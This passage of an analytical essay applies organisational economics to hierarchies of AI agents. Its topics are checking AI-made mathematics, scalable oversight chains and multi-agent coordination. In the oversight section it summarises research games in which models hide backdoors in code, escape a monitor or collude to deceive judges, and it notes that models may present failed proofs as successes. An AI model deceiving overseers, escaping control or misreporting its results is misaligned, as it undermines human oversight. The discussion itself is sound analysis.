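joiners. If joiners solve 80% of their problems and a question takes a tenth of a day, the span is 50. If the foremen solve three-quarters of the questions, only 5% of problems go any higher, and one master joiner can serve 200 joiners.

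If the owner at the top is the least knowledgeable person in the hierarchy and knows nothing that her agents don't, she can't answer any question that reaches her. By the formula, she could serve 500 agents who solve 98% of their problems, but she would add nothing to their work, and the cheapest organisation in Garicano's model would not include her.

The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. Xu and colleagues argue that this is often false for AI, because its errors look as authoritative as its correct answers and only someone who knows the field can tell them apart. Suppose an agent gets 80% of problems right, asks for help with 5%, and gets 15% wrong without noticing. An owner who waits for questions never sees the 15%. She has to check everything to find those mistakes, which lowers her span from 200 to 10, and even then she will find them only if she understands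 the work.

Sherwin Rosen gave a different reason in 1982. A manager's decisions, such as which chair to make, affect the output of everyone below them. If a better design raises each joiner's daily output from £100 to £110, it is worth £50 a day in a workshop of five and £5,000 in a factory of 500. Firms therefore gain most by letting the most able managers direct the most people, and small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. The only limit on how many people the best manager can direct is the time that supervision takes.

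If the owner's choice of design is 10% worse than her agents' would be, she loses 10% of the whole firm's output, and the loss grows with every copy she adds. In Rosen's market, the right to choose would pass to the agents, but she keeps it because she owns the firm.

Ability isn't a single quantity, though. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) gives the example of a port, where one specialist understands customs inspections, another understands loading, and a coordinator has to know how inspections, berths and inland transport fit together. Expertise in one field doesn't make up for ignorance of another when a question involves both. A human coordinator could therefore remain useful supervising agents with more expertise, provided no agent also understands how the parts fit together. The owner also still knows best what she wants from the firm.

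### The right to decide and control over decisions

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who lacks information may approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority even though the boss keeps formal authority.

In a simplified version of their model, the owner learns which of several options is best for her with probability E. If she doesn't, her agent knows the options with probability e and proposes the one its training inclines it towards. This is also the best one for her with probability c. Otherwise it is worth nothing to her but does no harm, so she accepts every proposal. Her chance of getting the best option is

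E + (1 − E)·e·c

| How often the owner knows the best option (E) | Agent's choice suits her 99% of the time | Agent's choice suits her 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 96% |
| 2% | 94% | 58% |

The table assumes the agent is informed 95% of the time. A knowledgeable owner does about as well whether or not her agent shares her aims, because she rarely relies on it. An ignorant owner with a faithful agent does nearly as well as a knowledgeable one, but with an unfaithful agent she gets what she wants little more than half the time. She also can't easily find out which kind she has, because she can't tell whether a given proposal was the best one.

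Aghion and Tirole found that an owner who gives up some control may get better proposals, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good ideas. If effort is no burden to the agent, the owner gains little this way but still loses control. They also showed that overload and urgency increase subordinates' real authority without any change in the rules, and a person in charge of fifty fast agents faces both.

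A company can even accept legal or moral responsibility for decisions it didn't really make. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of ten mathematical results but credited the arguments to its model.

Bonomi analyses a much older case, in which voters have formal authority over politicians who know more than they do. Two candidates who want to win office choose how much effort to put into designing a policy that would benefit everybody equally. The better the electorate understands policy on average, the more effort both put in. Voters don't have to write the policy, but if they can't recognise a good one, candidates have less reason to work on it. Similarly, if raters can't recognise good work, training might do little to push an agent towards producing it.

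Giving the best informed more voting power would improve policies of this kind. But when groups want different things, it would also direct more public money to the groups with the extra votes. As with the agent's proposals, the benefit of letting the informed party decide depends on how closely its aims match everyone else's.

### Is checking easier than doing?

A supervisor who doesn't understand how work is done can still judge some work by its result. A customer who has never done any woodworking can sit on a chair and feel it wobble. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take a long search, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 in a minute.

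The argument is weaker when the result takes years to appear or when a fault could be anywhere. Sitting on a chair shows that it holds today, but not that the glue will last ten years. Before accepting a 200-page argument, a reader has to be satisfied with every step, while its author had to find only one line of reasoning that worked. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review.

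A much larger test came eight months later, on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had produced most of them, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some results without such a proof could contain problems.

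The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

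Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results that Lean had not checked.

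Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on roughly nine in ten. According to the prompt, even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution", which may encourage a model to present a failed attempt as a success. If readers accepted 1% of some 3,600 failed attempts, about 36 of the published results would be wrong. Publishing the failures would help outsiders estimate how often readers accept a convincing but false proof.

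Human readers had trouble with the papers even when they reported no specific error. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were rubbish. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive about how the papers he looked at cited other authors.

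### What a formal proof settles

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It doesn't matter how long the proof is, who wrote it or whether anyone finds it convincing. Whoever runs the check must confirm that the author hasn't added axioms or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post about OpenAI's August results, claims no competence to judge the mathematics but still explains how the machine check guarantees it.

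Checking of this kind can take less time than doing the work. OpenAI says that its model spent about 88 hours on a proof for a million-dollar prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and that writing the proof in Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

But Lean checks a proof only against the statement as someone typed it. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so a formula that looks like the one in a textbook can mean something slightly different. A theorem about every object with certain properties can also be true merely because no such object exists. Someone who knows the field therefore still has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, though this usually takes much less time than reading the whole proof.

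A Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

They wrote a false proof that factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the left side gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The claim was true and the formal proof was valid, but the argument the model was asked to translate was wrong.

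Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code. The paper controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

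They also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim covers all possible texts, including the most ambiguous, so we can infer little from it about how hard it is to check one particular paper.

The mismatch matters to the owner of a hierarchy because the paper is the part people read. The Lean proof is enough if she relies only on the final theorem, but not if she wants to reuse a method from the middle of the paper. Two months after the release, mathematicians were still trying to follow the Navier–Stokes argument. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the independent group advising on AI and mathematics called the October release the start of human understanding, not its completion.

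Mathematics also suits this kind of checking unusually well, because people can state most mathematical questions precisely. Orders such as "make a comfortable chair" or "find out whether this drug is worth testing" have no agreed translation into Lean, so agents working on them need a judge who understands what was asked.

### Supervisors of rising ability

If the owner can't judge her most capable agents, she might ask a trusted, slightly less capable AI system to judge them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In a chain of such checks, a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger one passes, it becomes the trusted checker of the next, and so on up to the strongest agent.

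Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often this would work. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. They gave each model one score as a guard and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's score in the game is D points higher than the guard's, the guard's chance of winning is

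1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal score, and a 9% chance when 400 points behind. They measured general ability with scores from the public ranking site Chatbot Arena, but general ability does not necessarily translate directly into skill at a particular game. They assumed that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until the model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays perfectly.

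They studied four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers over three rounds, and a weaker judge picks one without seeing the source text.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

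Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to calculate the success rate of the best chain of up to twenty steps when the strongest opponent is 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell in all four games as the gap widened.

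These numbers are rough. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for chains without running any. They told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and all the models are now old. The backdoors were often obvious to people. Stronger opponents did better in that game because more of their code worked, and they were no better at hiding the backdoors that did work. The differences between games are more informative than the percentages. In Debate, the judges improved with general ability while the debaters' success stayed flat, which is the pattern an owner would want.

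A worked example shows why neither a short chain nor a long one is ideal. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, so it wins ten times out of eleven. Each extra point of general ability adds one point to the opponent's skill. The links succeed or fail independently, and the chain works only if every link succeeds.

| Links in the chain | Success if the total gap is 400 points | Success if it is 800 points |
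|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

More links make each step smaller, which helps the guards, but they also add places where the chain can break. The best chain has two links for the smaller gap and four for the larger one, which is twice as wide. Even with these lengths, the chance of success falls from 58% to 33%, about the square of 58%. If the guards' advantage is fixed, lengthening the chain cannot stop the chance of success from falling as the gap widens. Longer chains would do better if guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did, as in three of the four games.

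This brings back Williamson's problem, because losses multiply across layers. If each of four links succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time, which matches the share of the owner's intention that survives in the five-layer furniture firm. For all four to succeed 90% of the time, each has to succeed 97.4% of the time. The extra layers here let the owner supervise more capable agents, whereas in the furniture firm they let her direct more people.

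When several reviewers examine the same proposal, only one needs to catch a mistake, but in a chain of trusted supervisors, one failure is enough to put an untrustworthy system in charge of the links above it. Real links may also depend on one another. If four links each succeed 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 66% of the time when their failures are independent and 90% of the time when they all fail in the same cases. But if an untrustworthy supervisor passes its check and helps the next one pass too, later checks offer no chance of recovery.

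The owner would have to repeat the procedure whenever she introduces a stronger model. Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life for control, assuming that any failure is permanent. If each new model carries a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven models, or three and a half years if she introduces two a year.

### Help for the human judge

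In debate, the owner judges the work herself while opposing models point out each other's mistakes. The hope is that she won't need to understand all of the work. If one agent claims that a chair will hold and the other names the joint that will fail, she only has to check that joint. The method requires the debaters to genuinely oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced ones might cooperate to deceive the judge. It also requires truth to be easier to defend than falsehood. The debates in *SLMJury* never beat their strongest participant, which offers little encouragement.

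AI-assisted review worked better in one case from October 2026. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mistranslation in a particular lemma of the Navier–Stokes paper. In less than four minutes, it found the extra derivative and gave the page and the lines of code, which they could check themselves. Astra shortened the search, but the mathematicians already knew where to look and could understand what it found.

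The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the one that produced the manuscripts, about one of the high-profile results. Sol called it "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Sol may have been right, or it may have failed to follow a correct proof. Someone who doesn't understand the proof can't tell which, because Sol's verdict, unlike Astra's, included no specific point to check.

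### When checking is what runs out

If agents make work cheap while people remain the only reliable judges, judgement becomes the scarce input. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this idea. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result can't fall in the same way, they argue, because it depends on human time and experience. They sort work by these two costs:

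| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They think this explains why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer projects, more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone.

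A firm may choose to leave work unchecked because checking costs too much. Suppose an agent produces a report for £1, and the report is right 80% of the time. A correct report earns the firm £100 and a wrong one costs it £200. An expert can catch every mistake for £50 per report. The firm makes an average of £39 per report without checks (80 − 40 − 1) and £29 with them (80 − 50 − 1), so it skips the checks. If each wrong report also does £200 of damage to other people, an unchecked report costs society £1 on average, while a checked one still brings in £29. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards such unverified work, and they recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the damage.

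Their conclusion assumes that human checking won't become much cheaper. They reject AI checking as a substitute because AI systems tend to miss the same errors, which agrees with the evidence on AI judges. Lean is a partial exception, since a proof checker applies fixed rules and doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Where people can state an order formally, verification costs can fall along with automation costs, and people's time limits only how fast the formal statements can be written and read. How tight the limit set by human checking will be depends on how much of the economy such methods can cover, which is an open question.

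Xu and colleagues place fallible AI inside Garicano's hierarchy and reach a less dramatic conclusion. In their model, someone must spend time validating and correcting the AI's output, and workers can do this only within their own field. They define the span of control as the number of workers per expert. When AI takes over the workers' tasks, firms hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can catch mistakes before they reach the experts. At first this narrows the span, because firms need fewer workers but about as many experts. As AI improves, the more knowledgeable workers refer fewer problems to the experts, so firms need fewer experts and the span widens.

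The result changes when AI augments the workers instead. They can solve more problems with less knowledge of their own, so firms lower their hiring standards. Firms also lower their standards for entry-level workers when AI augments or replaces experts. The span first narrows and later widens in these cases too. Xu and colleagues let the AI's rate of confident error vary separately from its ability, because better models don't always make fewer such errors. If that rate fell to almost zero, there would be much less to validate.

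Both the narrowing and the later widening happen in firms where human experts still understand the hardest work. The model shows how a firm should divide checking among people who can do it, but it doesn't help an owner whose agents produce solutions no employee can follow. OpenAI's latest claim comes close to that situation. In October 2026 it announced a proof concerning the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists want to be convinced the proof is correct before they release it.

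Xu and colleagues assume firms can hire as much knowledge as they are willing to pay for. Catalini and colleagues ask where that knowledge will come from, because people learn to judge work largely by doing the simpler parts of it first. If agents do those parts, fewer juniors will become the experts who check agents later. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters, while senior employment hardly changed. That fits both theories, and it is too early to know whether the loss of junior jobs will lead to a shortage of people competent to judge the work.

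## Would a hierarchy made entirely of AI agents stop growing?

Every hierarchy described so far includes people, if only to check some of the work, and their limited time restricts what the agents can do. Suppose the furniture maker hands over management as well. AI agents make the plans, give the orders and check the results, and she only owns the firm. If human limits are what keep firms small, there might never be a reason for this one to stop growing.

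### The case for unlimited growth

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He was describing future agents that can do almost anything a person can. His main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai. The copies could plan every product, review every change to Google's code and answer every customer, and Google could start more of them whenever there was more to manage.

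These managers would all want the same thing, so none of them would put a career or a department ahead of the company. A central model would learn from everything its copies saw, and those copies would exchange internal states instead of words. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

Another copy of an excellent engineer would cost only the computing it used, so the company could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies and spend far more on decisions at the top. Patel thinks Google might sensibly pay $100 billion a year for the central model's computing. In Qian's model, the owner likewise buys the most effort at the top.

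Patel also discusses the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, and nobody can copy people. An AI firm could copy a successful team, or its whole organisation, and keep the versions that did best.

Hadfield and Koh likewise think the obstacles to unlimited growth seem to apply to humans and not to AI, and they add two economic reasons for AI firms to be large. First, agents produce data as they work, and a firm can use that data to improve every copy at once, whereas a human firm has to teach each new worker separately. A bigger AI firm would therefore learn faster and make its products more cheaply. Second, an agent trained to design chairs may also be good at designing boats, so the firm can enter more industries. In a model that Koh developed with two other economists,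 a gradual fall in the cost of keeping many skills in one firm can suddenly turn an economy of specialised firms into one with a few huge ones.

Patel is "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right. Current agents fall well short of it, since copies of the same model have misread each other's orders and tend to miss the same mistakes. He also mentions that it may be worth keeping communication in words or some other compact code, because compressing a thought forces the sender to work out what matters in it.

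### A best size that depends on coordination

We need a model in which size has both benefits and costs to predict how large an AI firm would become. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) provide one in *Organizing Intelligence*. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Koh also co-wrote the chapter with Hadfield.

They separate competence, which is how good a firm's members are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well the members work together as the firm grows. Coordination includes clear communication and shared aims. In their worked example, a firm with m members, competence L and average coordination y has

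output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(y−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work. It rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off at about 5.75. The last factor is the cost of dealing with more colleagues, and it shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1. To find the size at which output per member peaks, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to m and set the result to zero:

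1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − y)/(1 + m)

The best size is therefore

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

| Coordination (y) | Best number of members | Output per member in a firm of a million, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 7% |
| 0.78 | 7 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 37% |
| 0.97 | 57 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 93% |
| 1 or more | no limit | – |

When y is 1 or more, every new member raises the others' output, and the formula gives no best size. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold "supercooperative".

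The right-hand column shows that the limit on size weakens long before it disappears. At y = 0.75, members of a firm of a million would waste nearly all their effort. At y = 0.99, each member of that firm would produce only 7% less than in the ideal firm of 174, and any small advantage of size that the formula omits, such as cheaper oak, could make up for that.

Making workers more competent does not by itself change the best firm size. Imas and colleagues start with workers who are good at either coding or writing and bad at the other. L depends on the team's average skill at each task and stays low if the team is bad at either, so it is 1.8 for a team of coders and 5 for a balanced team. Replacing the team of coders with a balanced one raises output per person from 5.0 to 13.8 in a firm of six and from 4.8 to 13.2 in a firm of twelve. Both firms gain by the same factor, so six remains better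 than twelve. For the same reason, AI agents that outdo every human at both tasks but have a coordination of only 0.78 still do best in firms of about seven.

A coordinator who is poor at both coding and writing would produce only about 2.4 units alone, but if she joins a balanced team of six, the firm's output rises from 82.7 to 91.0, because her coordination of 0.97 raises the team's average from 0.75 to 0.78.

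Demand limits how large a firm of supercooperative agents grows. When demand is practically unlimited, the agents end up in one giant firm. In a small market, where nobody wants more than 200 units at any price, the firm stops growing once it has served the demand, and more competent agents make it smaller because fewer of them are needed. Small AI firms can also displace human ones. In one scenario, all twelve human specialists lose their jobs when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, and the best AI firm at that level has only eleven copies.

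Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and call their formula a little "ad hoc". Nobody has measured y for people or for AI agents. Taken literally, the formula could explain Wal-Mart's 910,000 employees only if coordination were 0.999998.

The formula makes more sense as a description of one team in which everybody's work affects everybody else's. In the example, twelve coders produce 59.5 units as two firms of six but only 57.2 as one firm of twelve. An owner could buy both firms, leave them alone and still get 59.5. Holmstrom and Tirole discuss this merger puzzle. The formula avoids it by assuming that the owner can't leave the teams alone.

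### What the threshold means for a hierarchy

The formula has no layers, but it can be compared with Williamson's. When a firm is large, its total output in the new model grows in proportion to m^y. In Williamson's model, N production workers with a span of s and a fidelity of α produce N × α^(n−1). Since n − 1 equals ln N/ln s, this is the same as

N^(1 + ln α/ln s)

So a hierarchy of Williamson's kind has a coordination of y = 1 + ln α/ln s. For the furniture firm, with α = 0.9 and s = 5, y is 0.93. Raising the fidelity α to 0.99 increases y to 0.994, and y reaches 1 only when fidelity is perfect.

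In Williamson's model, the owner keeps hiring as long as her total profit rises, so the furniture firm grew to nearly 20,000 people despite a y of 0.93. In the model of Imas and colleagues, competition favours the firm size that maximizes output per member, which is much smaller.

To get above 1, rather than just passing orders on intact, each layer of agents would have to improve them, as a foreman does when he corrects a mistake in the drawing for everyone below. The shared learning that Hadfield and Koh describe could have the same effect, because agents in a larger firm would then be more competent.

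### Do today's agents work well together?

The most systematic evidence comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave six kinds of task to single agents and to small teams, with the same tools, instructions and total computing. In some teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In others, the agents worked independently and a program simply joined their answers. The remaining teams debated as equals or combined debate with an orchestrator. The researchers tested 260 combinations in all, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

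| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator | Relative change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and types of team, the change was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines what they find. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team might assign one agent to the recipe, another to a list of materials that everyone can already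 see, and a third to the crafting. The extra messages between them use up computing that they need for the task.

Teams tended to be useless or harmful when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues tested this pattern in several ways, and it held up better than their other results. This suggests that teams will be less useful on today's tasks as models improve, though firms will presumably give the better models harder tasks.

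The experiment's most important limit is that each team had to share the computing budget that a single agent had to itself. A company that can run copies cheaply could give each one a full budget. The command-line and software tests also used only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. Developers have since released models newer than the nine tested, although Kim and colleagues report that similar arrangements worked best for leading models they had not used to fit their formula.

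For such a company, the fairer comparison is between using extra computing to add an agent and giving it to an agent the company already has. According to Imas and colleagues, Toby Ord found in 2026 that adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* describes a similar comparison, with four models, five team designs and two tests of multi-step reasoning. Given the same amount of computing, a single agent almost always matched or beat the teams. The researchers expect teams to become more useful when a task involves so much text that one agent loses track of it. The models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also out of date.

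*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) seems to contradict this. The baseline was self-consistency, a majority vote among one model's repeated answers. With equal compute, debate beat it by 1.3 percentage points, and a design in which models combine one another's answers beat it by 2.7 points. This shows that agents that read each other's work can do better than a majority vote, but it doesn't show that they do better than one agent that thinks for longer.

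Newer systems run far more agents. OpenAI has run thousands in parallel on open mathematical problems. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher there, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time. He also said that agents trained as a team easily settle into working separately, which is understandable because an agent gains little by coordinating until the others do too. Brown's estimate is one person's judgement, but he has seen much larger teams than any published experiment has tested.

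None of this gives a single value of y for AI agents, and there may not be one, because coordination depends on how the parts of the work fit together as well as on the agents. A thousand agents with a thousand unrelated tasks can do a thousand times as much as one agent, but on the Minecraft tasks, a few agents did worse than one.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. Imas and colleagues cite the larger figure as evidence that uncoordinated agents amplify errors. However, the factor estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. Wrong answers rose by much less, from 53% for single agents to 54% for teams with an orchestrator and 63% for independent teams. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification factor by itself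 had no significant relationship with success.

An orchestrator did catch some kinds of error. Agents working alone forgot or ignored something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, and the orchestrator reduced this to 8%. Misunderstandings between agents and conflicting assignments caused new failures, but only in 1.8% of cases. This rose to 12.4% in teams that combined an orchestrator with debate, so more communication made coordination worse.

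Many researchers classify such failures with MAST, a list of 14 types under three headings: badly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87% from the research that produced MAST and blame poor coordination. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks, since a single agent can also fail when a task is unclear.

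MAST also omits much of what goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems developers had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sorted them into 65 types. About 63% of the reports belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST makes finer distinctions between coordination failures, so the two lists probably reflect different interests. Still, a firm that solved every problem in MAST would have many others, because developers also have to build, connect and maintain the software around the agents.

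### Why copying the orchestrator doesn't remove the bottleneck

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with an orchestrator took almost four times as many turns as a single agent (27.7 compared with 7.2) and succeeded about as often. Everything passes through the orchestrator, so the other agents often have to wait for it. An AI firm can copy an overworked orchestrator in seconds, whereas a human firm with an overworked foreman would have to find and train another one.

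Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, explained in 1967 why extra workers help less than one might hope. Suppose that one orchestrator has to do 5% of a job, the planning, by itself, and that N subordinates can share the rest equally. The job then goes faster by a factor of

1/(0.05 + 0.95/N)

Ten subordinates make the hierarchy 6.9 times as fast, a hundred make it 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand make it 19.6 times as fast, but no number can make it more than 20 times as fast. Copying the orchestrator raises this limit only if the copies can share the planning.

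Two copies of an AI agent can easily share the planning when the plans are unrelated, such as one for chairs and another for boats. Sharing is harder when one copy plans the seat and the other plans the legs of the same chair. If both copies read everything, they will probably make compatible choices, but neither saves the other any reading. If they divide the reading, they know different things and may choose differently even though their weights are identical. If 20 details affect both plans and the copies have an independent 95% chance of matching on each, all 20 will match only about 36% of the time.

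One copy could make all the shared decisions and tell the others, but it would then become the new bottleneck. The copies could also negotiate, but Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rose with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7, so doubling the agents more than tripled the turns. They fitted this curve to a few averages from different types of team, so it is a poor guide to what a thousand agents would do. When they varied team size directly, up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and an orchestrator-led team using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

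A hierarchy avoids much of this communication between agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but if each agent except the top one reports to a single superior, there are only 99 links. Kim and colleagues tested teams with a single orchestrator and no managers in between, so their results provide little evidence about whether a hierarchy of agents with many layers would work.

Standards can also reduce how much planning copies have to share. If the firm decides once that every seat has four holes of a fixed size in fixed places, the planners for seats and legs can stop consulting each other about the holes. If standards settle 18 of the 20 shared details, the chance that the other two both match is 90%. But a new design may need new standards, and somebody has to choose those for the whole firm.

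The usual advice to put the most able member at the top may not apply to orchestrators. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on the web research task, and teams with strong subordinates beat teams with a strong orchestrator for all three developers. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator over strong subordinates scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team of only strong models. The orchestrator's decisions may have been fairly simple here, so the result may have depended on how well its subordinates searched. One task is too little evidence to reverse Rosen's conclusion, especially for a large firm whose top agent would have to decide what to produce.

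### How long does a large firm take to think?

Even an orchestrator that delegates well has to wait for results to come up through the layers. The economist Roy Radner studied this delay in 1993 by treating managers as processors that add numbers. Each can add one number to its total per step, either a raw sales figure or another manager's total.

One manager needs 100 steps to add 100 figures. Ten managers can each add ten figures in ten steps. They then combine their ten totals in pairs, which leaves five totals, then three, two and one, so the whole job takes 14 steps. With 50 managers it takes eight, and hiring more doesn't help, because the rounds of combining still have to happen one after another.

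The delay grows very slowly with the size of the firm. Adding up a million figures takes at least 21 steps, less than three times as many as adding up a hundred. If each step took an AI manager one minute, a firm could add up a million sales figures in 21 minutes. Imas and colleagues cite Radner's paper in support of large firms, as showing that efficient information processing can produce increasing returns to scale.

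Sums are especially easy to combine because managers can add figures in any order and lose nothing. They can't simply add up plans for the parts of a chair. If the group planning the legs discovers that oak is too heavy, the group planning the seat may have to start again, and a new round of reports has to pass through the layers. Each round may take only minutes, but tightly connected parts require more rounds. The firm can also reduce the delay by letting lower layers decide more for themselves, at the risk that their decisions don't fit together.

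### Who tells the firm that it is wrong?

Patel himself doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy. Following Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. Planning inside a firm may be faster and more efficient for a while, but a firm that grows too large may lose touch with what its customers want.

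Suppose the furniture firm buys its oak from independent sawmills. If its agents plan badly and waste wood, they can see it in the bills. If the firm then buys every sawmill and every forest, its agents set the price of oak themselves, and a mistake in their calculations no longer causes a loss that an outsider can see. Customers can still refuse to buy the chairs, but the agents can learn from this only that something is wrong, not where. This problem doesn't depend on human weaknesses, and copies that agree perfectly have no advantage in dealing with it.

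Patel also expects a sharper conflict between shareholders and the AI managers. The managers would know everything that happens in the company, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. So the copies could work against the shareholders even if they never worked against one another.

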